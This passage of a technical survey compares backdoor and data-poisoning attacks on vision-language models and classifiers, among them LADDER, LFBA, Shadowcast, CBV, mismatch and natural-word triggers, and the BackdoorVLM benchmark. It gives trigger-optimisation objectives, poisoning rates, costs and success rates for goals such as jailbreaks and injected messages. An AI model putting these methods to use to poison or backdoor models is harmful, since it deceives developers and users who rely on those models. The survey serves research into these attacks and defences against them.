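| Visibility and robustness | 94.83% | 0.20 | 64.62% |
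| Effectiveness only | 99.88% | 2.94 | 11.42% |

(The 82.52% for the full search is lower than the 90.23% in the main test, presumably because of different runs or settings.)

The search that used only visibility and robustness looked for faint, low-frequency changes without retraining or using any model, and its trigger reached an ASR of 94.83%. The 210 retrainings added about 5 points to the ASR and 18 points to the ASR after processing, though part of this gain may come from the larger change to the picture.

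Liu and colleagues also got good results by adding random noise to the low frequencies without any search. At a noise size of 0.25, the attack success rate was 86.12%, falling to 81.51% after processing. At 0.5, it was 95.89%, falling to 91.70%. An attacker willing to accept a somewhat more visible trigger could therefore skip the search and lose very little effectiveness.

This also helps explain why the choice of surrogate hardly mattered. Liu and colleagues tested all 16 surrogate-victim pairings of four architectures (three convolutional networks and a vision transformer). The ASR stayed between 99.07% and 99.97%, and using the same architecture for both didn't reliably raise it. But in VL-Trojan, an image trigger made on the wrong encoder could fail almost completely. LADDER's victims train all their layers on the poisoned data, so they can learn to detect the trigger whichever surrogate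 was used. VL-Trojan's victim has a frozen encoder, so it can only use a trigger that the encoder already responds to.

LADDER did much worse against three defences that change how the victim trains. They cut its ASR on CIFAR-10 to 25.0%, 5.2% and 0%.

### LFBA, a simpler search

LFBA came slightly earlier. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, also search for three low frequencies and the amount by which to change each one. They use simulated annealing and combine two goals in a single score:

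$$\text{score} = \text{loss of the retrained surrogate} + \text{size of the change}.$$

LFBA's surrogate is a "semi-trained" classifier, which the attacker trains a little further on each newly poisoned dataset. LFBA does not score robustness separately, so it relies entirely on the restriction to low frequencies to make the trigger robust.

In LFBA's published algorithm, the attacker draws each new trigger at random and keeps it only if it beats the best so far. Ordinary simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but here the temperature only determines when the search stops, so the algorithm as described is a random search with a fixed budget. The number of retrainings equals the number of temperature steps times the number of candidates per step. Qiao and colleagues give neither number, so LFBA's total is hard to compare with LADDER's 210 retrainings.

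LFBA's results are very similar to LADDER's. Its ASR was between 99.72% and 99.97% on five datasets, four of which were also used to test LADDER. After image processing, its ASR on CIFAR-10 averaged 94.06% over eight settings, which differ slightly from LADDER's. On the six settings used for both attacks, LFBA averaged 92.6% and LADDER 91.1%. When LFBA searched the whole spectrum, its average after processing dropped to 9.04%.

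LADDER's triggers are a little fainter than LFBA's. The difference is largest on CelebA, where LADDER changes the image about a quarter less. Otherwise, LADDER's population, crossover and three separate scores seem to add little to what a simpler search finds in the same small space.

Qiao and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, LFBA's ASR was above 86% at a rate of 0.5% but only about 20% at 0.1% (50 poisoned images). On the traffic signs, it was still around 80% at 0.1%. The choice of trigger should matter most at such low rates, but these tests don't compare LFBA's triggers with random low-frequency ones. The version of LFBA published in 2025 adds tests on vision transformers, which many VLMs use as image encoders, but these tests were also on classifiers.

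### Would these searches work for a VLM?

The biggest obstacle is the frozen image encoder, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Under the Skin* makes backdoors much harder to plant through images than through text. In LLaVA-1.6, they count about 428 million parameters in the encoder and about 70 million in the smaller modules that connect it to the language model. Their own attack starts with a model that already has a text backdoor and uses the model's gradients to find an image that activates that backdoor, rather than planting one through images.

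A frozen encoder might not respond to triggers as faint as LADDER's. If the surrogate were a VLM with a frozen encoder, a trigger that the encoder didn't respond to would leave a high loss after retraining, so in principle the search would move towards stronger or different waves. The attacker would probably have to accept a trigger that is more visible and depends much more on guessing the victim's encoder.

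A frequency-based trigger can still work when the encoder is frozen. In *FreqDoor*, the attacker blends part of the frequency spectrum of a fixed second picture into each poisoned image and trains only the connector. On COCO photographs, the ASR was 89.3% for the VLM BLIP-2, 83.6% for InstructBLIP and 54.5% for LLaVA. But the attacker poisoned 40% of the training data, eight times the share in LADDER's main tests, and also controlled the training. Blurring the pictures cut the ASR on LLaVA to under 10%, so putting a trigger in the frequency spectrum doesn't by itself make it robust.

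Open-ended output is a smaller problem. The attacker has the surrogate's weights and can compute its loss on the target sentence, but that loss is a less reliable guide than it is for a classifier. Suppose the target answer has five tokens. After retraining with trigger A, the surrogate gives the opening token a probability of 0.1 and each later token 0.9. With trigger B, it gives every token 0.58. The probability of the whole answer is about 6.6% in both cases,

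$$0.1 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.58^5 \approx 0.066,$$

so the two triggers have the same loss. If the model always picks the most probable token, B works every time, while A fails whenever some other opening word has a probability above 0.1. The attacker could avoid this by generating answers and counting the successes, but that makes each evaluation slower.

Retraining is more practical when the runs are short. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned each poisoned LLaVA model in about 20 minutes, so 210 retrainings would take 70 hours, or about three days. The VL-Trojan victim model, however, was trained on about 20 times as many examples, counting repeats. If training time grows in proportion, a search with runs of that length would take about two months on the same hardware.

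Noise in training would also affect the search. Two runs with the same trigger can give different results because the order of the examples and other choices are random. If the candidates' results differ by less than this variation, the search selects partly by luck. The attacker could average several runs per candidate, but averaging five would increase the number of retrainings from 210 to 1,050.

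### No published test with queries

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to optimise an image trigger by querying the victim VLM and then poison that model's training data with it. Zhong and colleagues observe that most backdoor attacks on VLMs assume access to the model's internals or change the training objective. For example, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) optimises an image trigger directly on the target encoder and then retrains that encoder to respond to it. Other attacks don't search for a trigger, such as *Phantasia* (2026), which uses random noise.

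Evolutionary search has also been used to find triggers for related kinds of model. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to pick rare words as triggers for text-to-image models. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacks vision-language-action models, which control robots and often contain a VLM. Its trigger is a small shift in a robot arm's starting position, described by only six numbers. As in LADDER, a genetic search scores each candidate on a briefly trained surrogate. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, but the trigger reaches the model through the robot's joint readings, not through the model's image encoder.

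*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes the closest match, an attack that combines a shifted arm position with a faint noise pattern in the camera image. They poisoned 20% of the demonstrations used to train SmolVLA, a small robot-control model built on a VLM. Their genetic search, which also scores candidates on a surrogate, chooses the arm position and two seeds, numbers that a program uses to generate the noise. Because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated patterns, crossover and mutation can't gradually improve the noise, and the search for it amounts to trying patterns at random.

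On a cube-sorting task, the combined trigger worked 79% of the time and never activated the backdoor when only part of it was present. On a pick-and-place task, it worked 43% of the time, but an incomplete trigger activated the backdoor in 46% of cases. Syeda and Elmahallawy don't report how well the image pattern works as a trigger without the arm position, or whether the selected seeds work better than random ones.

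## Poisoning a hidden model without querying it

Many attackers who poison a VLM never query it. Some compute gradients on a public model and rely on the attack transferring to the hidden one. Others use a trigger that VLMs already recognise, such as the colour of an object or a common word, so they don't need to optimise a pattern.

### Copying another picture's embedding

Suppose an attacker wants a VLM to describe junk food as healthy. In Shadowcast, the attacker takes photographs of healthy meals, with captions that praise the food, and changes each photograph very slightly so that an image encoder represents it almost as it would a hamburger. A person still sees a salad with a fitting caption, but the model receives an embedding close to a hamburger's and learns to respond to it by mentioning vitamins and fibre. After training, the model tends to describe real hamburgers as healthy.

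If $x_d$ is the healthy meal, $x_o$ a photograph of a hamburger and $F$ the encoder, the poisoned picture $x_p$ is the solution to

$$\min_{x_p}\; \|F(x_p) - F(x_o)\|_2 \quad \text{where} \quad \|x_p - x_d\|_\infty \le \tfrac{8}{255}.$$

No pixel value may change by more than 8 levels out of 255. The attacker pairs the two sets of photographs at random and optimises each picture separately, using gradients through $F$.

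The captions must be rewritten too, because an ordinary description of a salad may not mention health. Xu and colleagues ask a VLM to describe each picture, then have a language model rewrite the description to stress the target idea. They call the result clean-label because the caption fits the picture. Guo and colleagues disagree because they allow no changes to the captions.

Shadowcast needs no trigger at test time, so it can affect people the attacker has no contact with. However, the attacker cannot control who sees the poisoned responses, and anyone who asks the model about a hamburger may notice that something is wrong.

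Xu and colleagues first tested the attack with the victim's own encoder. With 50 poisoned pictures added to LLaVA-1.5's 3,500 training examples, the model identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden more than 95% of the time and mistook a check-engine light for a low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. Another task was to make the model describe playing video games as good for children's physical health. A clean LLaVA-1.5 already did so for about half the test pictures, so success rates on that task need to be compared with a baseline of about 50%.

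Xu and colleagues then trained VLMs on poisoned pictures made with a different VLM. They added pictures made with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 to LLaVA-1.5's training data, and pictures made with LLaVA-1.5 to MiniGPT-v2's. They plot the results but give no exact figures in the text. The attack generally still worked, though less well than when the pictures were made with the victim's own encoder. For LLaVA-1.5, success rose consistently with the number of poisoned pictures on every task, except on the junk food task when the pictures were made with MiniGPT-v2.

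Guo and colleagues reran Shadowcast on four VLMs. At a poisoning rate of 5%, its attack success rate was 56% to 58% for captions and 63% to 66% for questions about pictures. These figures probably understate how well the original attack works, because Guo and colleagues used 300 optimisation steps instead of 2,000, and they measured success on pictures with a trigger, which Xu and colleagues did not design the attack for.

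*DPOison-VL* (2026) uses the same Trump and Biden photographs on newer models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. It poisons preference tuning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

### Why some poison transfers

Shadowcast evidently transfers better than Liang and colleagues' image trigger, which nearly always failed when they made it on a different ViT encoder. One likely reason is the direction in which each attack moves the embedding. Liang and colleagues push a picture away from its original embedding, which can be done in many ways, and many of those may work only on the surrogate. Shadowcast pushes the embedding of a salad picture towards that of a hamburger picture. Any good encoder has to represent hamburgers, so a change that moves the salad towards them in one encoder has a fair chance of doing the same in another.

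Liang and colleagues' patch has to transfer to the victim's encoder both during training and on every later test picture, whereas Shadowcast perturbs only the training pictures. If a few of those perturbations fail to transfer, the pictures act as correctly captioned photographs of salads, and the attacker can add more poisoned pictures.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) describes how, for adversarial images, a gradient computed on a surrogate model can contain a large component specific to that model. Following that component improves the attack on the surrogate but makes the result unstable on models built differently.

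A common remedy is to optimise on several surrogates at once. As a simple picture, write the gradient from surrogate $k$ as $g + e_k$, where $g$ is the part that all the models share and $e_k$ is specific to one of them. The average over $K$ surrogates is

$$g + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k .$$

If the parts specific to each surrogate are unrelated and about equally long, the length of their average over $K$ surrogates shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so using four surrogates halves it. In practice the gain is often smaller, because many public encoders have similar designs and training data and so share some quirks.

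### A backdoor with targets chosen later

The "programmable backdoor" is the attack in which Lin and colleagues teach a model to describe whatever thumbnail is in the corner of a photograph, so that the attacker can choose a target caption $z$ after training. To hide the thumbnail $t(z)$ that fits this caption, the attacker searches for a faint pattern $\delta$ that affects a public encoder $\Phi$ in the same way:

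$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big\|\Phi(x \oplus \delta) - \Phi(x \oplus t(z))\big\|_2 .$$

Here $x \oplus \delta$ is a photograph with the pattern added to its corner, and $x \oplus t(z)$ is the same photograph with the thumbnail pasted there. A second version replaces the faint pattern with an opaque patch and rewards visual difference between the patch and the thumbnail.

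The only model the attacker needs for the poisoning is one that writes captions for the thumbnails. But the poison is easy to spot because every altered photograph has an unrelated picture in its corner and a caption that ignores the rest of the scene. The attacker also has to control the picture the model later receives.

Lin and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model's answer is close in meaning to the target caption, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 between their sentence embeddings. They tested targets that had not appeared in the poisoned data. The faint pattern, which changed pixel values by at most 16 levels out of 255, succeeded on 86% of Flickr8k photographs for LLaVA-1.6, 78% for Qwen3-VL and 82% for MiniGPT-v2. These rates are close to the practical maximum, since LLaVA-1.6's description passed the same test only 90% of the time when it saw the target picture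 alone.

A clean model, tested as a control, described the visible thumbnail in 43% of cases, so a good part of the thumbnail's 92% success on the poisoned LLaVA-1.6 doesn't come from the backdoor. For the hidden triggers, the clean model's rate was 2% or less, so nearly all of their success comes from the poisoned training.

Lin and colleagues found that the faint pattern often works better if the attacker first blurs the corner of the photograph slightly. For one trigger that they picked because it worked well, blurring raised the ASR on new pictures from 65% to 95%. They optimised that trigger on 80 photographs, which takes about 320 seconds. Optimising on 400 photographs, which takes about 1,600 seconds, gave an ASR of 81% without blurring.

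In a separate test, they optimised triggers on several surrogate models at once instead of tailoring them to one victim. The ASR was 74% to 80% for the faint pattern and 81% to 82% for the patch, a few points below the main results. This is good evidence of transfer to a hidden model only if the surrogates did not include the victim's encoder. The distinction may not matter much to an attacker, since the developer may well have used a public encoder that is among the surrogates.

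### Poisoned pictures from a diffusion model

In CBV, the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and knows nothing about the architecture, weights or training of the models that will learn from it. In the main tests, the attack aimed to make a VLM output "dog" instead of "person" when a picture of people contained the trigger.

The trigger is a faint pattern that Guo and colleagues optimise on CLIP to make pictures match their captions less well. They use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw part of each training picture so that CLIP represents it more like a picture with the trigger. They don't add the pattern itself directly. A photograph of a dog would keep its dog caption but acquire some of the trigger's features, and training would then link those features to the word "dog".

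A diffusion model produces a picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step it estimates the score, which is the direction in which the noisy picture $x_t$ would become more like a natural image. Guo and colleagues add two terms to this score $s$:

$$s' = s + \lambda_I \nabla_{x_t} \cos\big(\phi(\tilde{x}_t), \phi(x_{\text{trig}})\big) + \lambda_T \nabla_{x_t} \cos\big(\phi(\tilde{x}_t), \psi(y_{\text{trig}})\big).$$

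Here $\tilde{x}_t$ is the current estimate of the finished picture, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. The added terms pull the picture towards the embeddings of a triggered picture $x_{\text{trig}}$ and its description $y_{\text{trig}}$, while the original score keeps the result looking natural. Removing the text term lowered the ASR on LLaVA-1.5 from 86% to 74%.

The attacker uses a heat map from an ordinary image classifier to confine the changes to the regions that matter most for recognising the subject. The method therefore requires CLIP, the classifier and the diffusion model, all of which are public. The attacker needs gradients from CLIP and the classifier, and must be able to run and differentiate through the diffusion model, but may not need gradients for the diffusion model's weights.

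Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data of LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2, InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL. The attack success rate was between 84% and 88% on both captioning and question answering. On LLaVA-1.5, it was about 60% when they poisoned 2% of the data and nearly 80% when they poisoned 4%.

The attack success rate for captions was slightly higher on InstructBLIP than on LLaVA-1.5, even though the pattern was made on CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 takes its image encoder from CLIP. This suggests that the attack doesn't depend on an exact match between encoders.

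Guo and colleagues don't report ASR for clean models, although a pattern designed to disturb CLIP might also affect an unpoisoned VLM. That effect is probably small, since five older clean-label attacks, run under mostly the same settings, had ASRs below 15%. Guo and colleagues also report almost no loss of normal performance, but LLaVA-1.5's CIDEr score fell from 131.2 to 121.1, which a careful developer might notice.

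Each poisoned picture took 28.7 seconds to make, compared with 205 seconds for Shadowcast on the same equipment. Xu and colleagues measured 86 seconds for Shadowcast on their own hardware, so the speed advantage depends on the setup.

### Mismatches between picture and question

A frozen encoder may barely register a small patch, but it does register colours and objects, because a VLM needs them to answer ordinary questions. An attacker who builds the trigger from these features doesn't have to find a pattern that the encoder responds to or rely on one transferring from a surrogate model.

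Zhong and colleagues poison a hidden model without querying it by using questions that don't match their pictures. For example, if a photograph of a cat in a green tie comes with the question "What color tie is the cat wearing?", the attacker changes "cat" to "dog" and replaces the correct answer with a target word. After training on enough such examples, the model gives the target word when a question mentions something the picture doesn't show, but answers matching questions normally.

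Zhong and colleagues asked three open VLMs whether the new object was in the picture, and kept the example if at least two answered no. They also made a version that changes the picture instead of the question, using an image editor to recolour or replace an object.

The victim models were LLaVA-1.5, two sizes of Qwen2-VL and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision, each tuned on 5,000 clean examples plus the poisoned examples. With 250 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was above 99% for altered questions and 91% to 99% for altered pictures. With 50, swapping objects in the question still gave a rate of 89% to 96% on the two models with reported results for this test.

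These figures are generous to the attack, because they count a picture as a success if at least one of its mismatched versions activates the backdoor. Zhong and colleagues use a list of nine colours, so a question about a red bus can have up to eight mismatched versions. If each version worked only 40% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would work

$$1 - 0.6^8 \approx 98\%$$

of the time. They also measured success per attempt, which is a stricter test, and found that it rises with the poisoning rate.

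The results are less stable than the averages suggest. On the larger Qwen2-VL, swapping objects in the question reached 99.9% with 5,000 clean examples, but 36% with 3,000 and 47% with 1,000, all at a 5% poisoning rate. The run with 3,000 clean examples had 150 poisoned ones, while another run with 5,000 clean examples reached 95% with only 50. The number of poisoned examples can't explain this, so the outcome may depend heavily on chance or training details.

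The models also didn't learn a general idea of mismatch. A backdoor trained on wrong colours rarely responded to wrong objects, or vice versa. The ASR in these tests was at most 21% and usually under 10%. False activations were rare for objects, at about 1% or less when the poisoning rate was 2%. For colours they reached 6.8% on LLaVA-1.5, perhaps because colours such as brown and red are harder to tell apart. Adding ordinary questions about colours to the poisoned data reduced these false activations.

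*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a visual concept alone as the trigger, without the mismatch. The attacker poisons only the training examples that contain a chosen concept, such as a dog, and any later picture of a dog can activate the backdoor.

### Ordinary words

The trigger can also be a word that users type anyway. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop's search tool that promotes one product whenever a customer mentions T-shirts. Without using any model, the attacker takes training examples that contain the word and replaces their correct output with the target output.

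They tested the idea mainly on CLIP models tuned for composed image retrieval, in which the user supplies an image and text describing how the desired image should differ from it. In CIRR, a dataset of 28,225 examples, they chose a common noun that appeared in 116 examples. The table shows how often the attacker's image appeared in the top five results for new queries containing that word.

| What the attacker does | Training examples with the word that lead to the target | Target in top five |
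|---|---|---|
| Relabels every example with the word | 116 of 116 | 99.5% |
| Relabels some of them | 70 of 116 | 73.5% |
| Adds altered copies of other examples, with the word inserted | 70 of 186 | 56.6% |
| Adds examples with text written by ChatGPT | 70 of 186 | 2.3% |

Clean examples with the same word work against the attack, because they teach the model that the word has its usual meaning. An invented string doesn't have this problem. The attack succeeds almost every time only if the attacker can relabel all the clean examples, which requires control of the whole dataset. An attacker who can only contribute data is limited to the results in the last two rows of the table.

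The last two rows have the same number of poisoned examples but very different results. The ChatGPT texts were 15 to 30 words long and unrelated to their pictures. The model may have learned to recognise this kind of text instead of the trigger word, although Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to the quality of the examples.

The same pattern appeared on a fashion dataset, with both CLIP and BLIP-2. In a medical question dataset, 10 of the 4,919 examples contained the trigger word. Relabelling all 10 gave an ASR of 99.6%, and relabelling 5 gave 46.5%. These percentages are less precise than they look, because the test set had only about 20 natural questions with the word, which Zhang and colleagues expanded to 312 by inserting words and swapping synonyms.

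Zhang and colleagues can also strengthen or weaken the backdoor by altering the poisoned images during training. This step uses the victim model's gradients, so it is not black-box.

### Access, cost and evidence

Using surrogate gradients takes much less time than a search that retrains a model for every candidate. Fifty Shadowcast pictures take about 72 minutes, compared with about 70 hours for a LADDER-style search on a VLM. The success rates below come from different tasks and definitions of success, so they can't be used to rank the attacks.

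| Attack | What the attacker must hold | Main cost | Evidence on VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-based search | Access to a model's outputs; for LADDER, a surrogate to retrain | 46,800 text encodings in the example for VL-Trojan; 210 retrainings for LADDER | VL-Trojan's text trigger, combined with an image trigger, reached 98% to nearly 100% on OpenFlamingo when made on surrogates; LADDER has been shown only on classifiers |
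| Shadowcast | Another VLM's image encoder, with gradients | 86 seconds per poisoned picture | Over 80% and over 95% on two tasks with LLaVA-1.5's own encoder; weaker but generally effective between three VLMs |
| Programmable backdoor (Lin and colleagues) | Public image encoders, with gradients; control of the later picture | 320 to 1,600 seconds per faint trigger | 74% to 82% on three VLMs with triggers not tailored to the victim |
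| CBV | CLIP, a classifier and a diffusion model; control of the later picture | 28.7 seconds per poisoned picture | 84% to 88% on four VLMs at a 5% poisoning rate |
| Mismatch (Zhong and colleagues) | Public models to prepare and check the data | No search; several model calls per example | 91% to 100% on four VLMs at 5%, counting any one success per picture |
| Ordinary words (Zhang and colleagues) | Training examples to relabel or copy; no model | No search; relabelling only | From 2% to nearly 100% on CLIP, depending on control of the dataset |

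## Do optimised triggers beat simple ones?

Searching for a trigger is worthwhile only if the result works better than a word or patch the attacker could have picked by hand. The most direct comparison is in *BackdoorVLM*, which ran twelve attacks on two open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, under the same training conditions. The researchers mixed about 200 poisoned examples into 20,000 clean ones (a poisoning rate of roughly 1%), then tuned the language model and the connector while keeping the image encoder frozen.

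The benchmark has five attacker goals. In targeted refusal, the model declines to answer. In malicious injection, it answers normally and then adds the attacker's sentence. A jailbreak makes it comply with harmful requests. Concept substitution makes it write "banana" where it should write "car", and perceptual hijack makes it describe the Mona Lisa regardless of what the picture shows.

VL-Trojan is the only one of the twelve attacks whose text trigger comes from a search.

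### A searched string against an invented word

The simplest text trigger in the benchmark is one invented word, inserted at a random place in the question. This word and VL-Trojan both succeeded at least 98% of the time on four of the five goals, on both models. With so little room for improvement, those four goals can't show whether the search helped. Only concept substitution separates the triggers:

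| Trigger | LLaVA, refusal | LLaVA, concept substitution | Qwen, refusal | Qwen, concept substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One invented word | 100.0% | 73.0% | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| Four odd words | 100.0% | 61.2% | 99.9% | 69.8% |
| An ordinary sentence | 100.0% | 53.1% | 100.0% | 18.2% |
| Invented word and noise patch | 100.0% | 77.5% | 100.0% | 38.8% |
| VL-Trojan (searched string and optimised patch) | 100.0% | 68.3% | 100.0% | 55.9% |

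The invented word alone beat VL-Trojan by 4.7 points on LLaVA and 21.6 on Qwen. VL-Trojan also adds a patch to the image, so the closer comparison is the invented word paired with a patch of random noise. That pair beat VL-Trojan by 9.2 points on LLaVA but lost to it by 17.1 on Qwen.

Some of these differences may be chance, because the benchmark reports no repeated runs. On Qwen, adding a noise patch to the invented word halved its success rate, from 77.5% to 38.8%. The four odd words include the invented word but did worse than that word alone. The benchmark also reports two sets of results for what looks like the same test, a noise patch on LLaVA at a 5% poisoning rate. They differ by about 7 points on concept substitution and 6 on perceptual hijack. If training runs vary that much, a gap of 4.7 points could easily be chance.

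The gap between the best and worst hand-picked text triggers is also larger than the gap between the best one and VL-Trojan. On Qwen, the hand-picked triggers range from 18.2% to 77.5%. At this poisoning rate, an attacker could gain more by trying a few simple triggers than by running VL-Trojan's search.

### How the benchmark rebuilt VL-Trojan

The benchmark uses its own version of VL-Trojan, whose search produced a string of only three letters. On four goals, this string did about as well as the invented word, which has eight letters. This may be because the search found a good trigger, or because any odd three-letter string works with 200 poisoned examples. Testing a random three-letter string would have settled this, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

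The victim models also differ. Liang and colleagues attacked OpenFlamingo with its language model frozen, whereas the benchmark tuned the whole language model, which reads the text trigger. This probably made any text trigger easier to learn. With 58 poisoned examples on OpenFlamingo, VL-Trojan's text trigger succeeded about 1% of the time. With about 200 on the benchmark's models, the text trigger alone succeeded at least 95% of the time on every goal except concept substitution.

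For the image trigger, the researchers optimised a 30-by-30-pixel patch on 500 pictures and pasted it into the bottom-right corner. Their supplement describes the objective as minimising the distance between the patched picture's embedding and those of the clean picture and its text, whereas Liang and colleagues pushed these embeddings apart. If the supplement is accurate, the benchmark tested a patch designed to change the embedding as little as possible. The supplement's wording may be a mistake, since the models could learn to recognise the patch when training encouraged it.

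### Why the text trigger takes over

When the researchers showed the trained models only VL-Trojan's image trigger, it succeeded 0.0% to 3.9% of the time across all goals and both models. The text trigger alone did almost as well as the two together. On Qwen, for instance, concept substitution worked 51.4% of the time with the text trigger alone, 3.2% with the image trigger alone, 55.9% with both and 1.5% with neither.

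One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages what a trigger adds when it comes first and what it adds when the other trigger is already there. If $v$ is the success rate, the text trigger's share is

$$\phi_{\text{text}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{text}) - v(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{image})\big].$$

For the Qwen figures, this attributes $\tfrac{1}{2}(49.9 + 52.7) = 51.3$ points to the string and 3.1 to the patch, out of the 54.4 points that the two triggers jointly add.

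Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, applied the same measure to InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions. Their $v$ measures how much closer the output is to the attacker's target than to the correct picture. They ran 18 tests, covering three pairs of triggers, two poisoning methods and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. In every test, the text trigger's share was between 0.74 and 1.00, the image trigger's was at most 0.14, and the two triggers together had slightly less effect than the sum of their separate effects. InstructPix2Pix produces pictures rather than text, so text triggers can dominate outside VLMs too.

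The training loss helps explain this. It is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the target token, and its gradient with respect to that token's raw score is $p - 1$. At first $p$ is near zero, so each poisoned example changes the model a lot. Once the model has learned the text trigger and $p$ is 0.99, the gradient is a hundredth of its maximum size, which leaves almost no signal for learning the patch as well. Longer training doesn't help much. In *BackdoorVLM*, a noise patch paired with the invented word was still almost useless on its own after five passes through the data.

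The figures of 0.0% to 3.9% come from models that had learned the text trigger at the same time, so they don't show that VL-Trojan's image trigger is useless. The benchmark included no model trained on VL-Trojan's patch alone. Liang and colleagues did train one, with 99.94% success on the encoder they made the patch for.

A further experiment was designed to make the models use the patch. For each poisoned example, the researchers added one copy with only the text trigger and one with only the patch, both labelled with the correct answer. The model could then fit the data only by checking for both triggers. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when both were present.

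| Goal | LLaVA, word and noise patch | LLaVA, VL-Trojan | Qwen, word and noise patch | Qwen, VL-Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 81.7% | 98.8% | 93.6% | 98.4% |
| Malicious injection | 45.6% | 96.8% | 67.1% | 66.8% |
| Jailbreak | 24.0% | 99.3% | 76.8% | 98.9% |
| Concept substitution | 26.8% | 62.6% | 16.4% | 33.8% |
| Perceptual hijack | 49.6% | 77.8% | 84.7% | 92.7% |

VL-Trojan did better in nine of the ten comparisons, some by a wide margin. For jailbreaks on LLaVA, its text trigger worked 0.1% of the time alone and 99.3% with the patch, so the model had clearly learned to detect the patch. The invented word worked 19.7% of the time alone and 24.0% with the noise patch, so that model hardly used the patch.

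This is the benchmark's best evidence for optimisation, but VL-Trojan's patch is always in the same corner, while the noise patch appears at random positions and may be harder to learn for that reason alone. Another attack in the benchmark blends a fixed, unoptimised pattern into the most important parts of the picture and marks words in the question with symbols. On Qwen, it beat VL-Trojan on four of the five goals, mostly by small margins, but on LLaVA, VL-Trojan won all five. This difference between the models is expected if the researchers made VL-Trojan's patch on CLIP, because LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder and Qwen2.5-VL has its own.

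### Simple image triggers

Hand-picked image triggers vary far more than hand-picked text triggers. The table shows targeted refusal in *BackdoorVLM*.

| Image trigger | LLaVA, 1% poisoned | LLaVA, 5% poisoned | Qwen, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch of noise | 0.0% | 99.0% | 5.2% |
| Regular wave pattern | 0.0% | 98.8% | 14.0% |
| Second picture blended in at 20% | 97.3% | 99.4% | 64.3% |

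At a 1% poisoning rate, the blended picture worked almost every time on LLaVA and the small patch never did. The benchmark's researchers attribute this to the area each trigger covers, since a 30-by-30 patch fills less than 1% of a 336-by-336 picture, while a blended picture changes all of it. They attribute the wave pattern's failure to the models' robustness against such triggers. But it worked nearly as well as the others with five times as much poison, so the models can evidently learn it but need more examples.

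On LLaVA, the blended picture also challenges the case for optimisation. It achieved concept substitution 70.2% of the time without a text trigger, slightly more than VL-Trojan's 68.3% with both image and text triggers. On Qwen, the blended picture reached 36.3%, compared with VL-Trojan's 55.9%.

Raising the poisoning rate doesn't make all triggers equally effective. At a 5% rate, the small patch achieved perceptual hijack on LLaVA 65.4% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the blended picture.

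A patch's position may matter as much as its appearance. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* also used a 30-pixel patch on LLaVA-1.5, but always put it in the top-left corner. With 30 poisoned examples out of 3,000, the attack succeeded every time. In *BackdoorVLM*, a patch at random positions achieved nothing on the same model at the same 1% poisoning rate, with about 200 poisoned examples out of 20,000. The studies differ in other ways too, since the defence study trained only the connector and used a single question-answering dataset. Still, an attacker who has trouble with a small patch could try keeping it in one place before searching for an optimised trigger.

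The same defence study tested simple triggers on a newer family, Qwen3-VL, in four sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. A patch, a blended picture and an almost invisible pattern that a neural network adapts to each picture all succeeded every time, so newer and larger VLMs are not immune to old triggers. However, the study's main tests poisoned half of the training data, and the Qwen3-VL tests seem to have done the same. An optimised trigger cannot show an advantage at such a high poisoning rate.

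### Where optimisation could still pay

The benchmark used about 200 poisoned examples, enough for an invented word to work almost every time on most goals. A simple trigger may not be enough for an attacker who can place only 20 or 50. When Liang and colleagues ran tests with 58 examples, VL-Trojan's optimised patch nearly always worked, while a plain patch almost never did.

However, they made that patch using gradients from the victim's own encoder, so its success doesn't show that a query-based search would help with so few examples. The text trigger found by search failed in the same tests.

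The search could also be used to find short text triggers, but Liang and colleagues don't vary trigger length in their experiments, so their results can't show how many characters it saves.

Optimisation can also hide a trigger rather than strengthen it. In Lin and colleagues' programmable backdoor, the faint pattern worked slightly less often than the visible thumbnail it replaces, so the optimisation would look pointless if judged only by attack success rate.

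### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

Claims about low poisoning rates are hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. An attack that needs a fixed share becomes harder as the dataset grows, while one that needs 200 examples works as well in a dataset of a million as in one of 20,000.

Many experiments on VLMs can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training data, because they keep the clean data fixed and add more poison, which raises both. *EntropyScan* (2026) ran Shadowcast at eight poisoning rates from 0.14% to 5.71% and found that success rose with the rate. In the original Shadowcast setup of 3,500 training examples, the lowest and highest rates correspond to 5 and 200 poisoned pictures.

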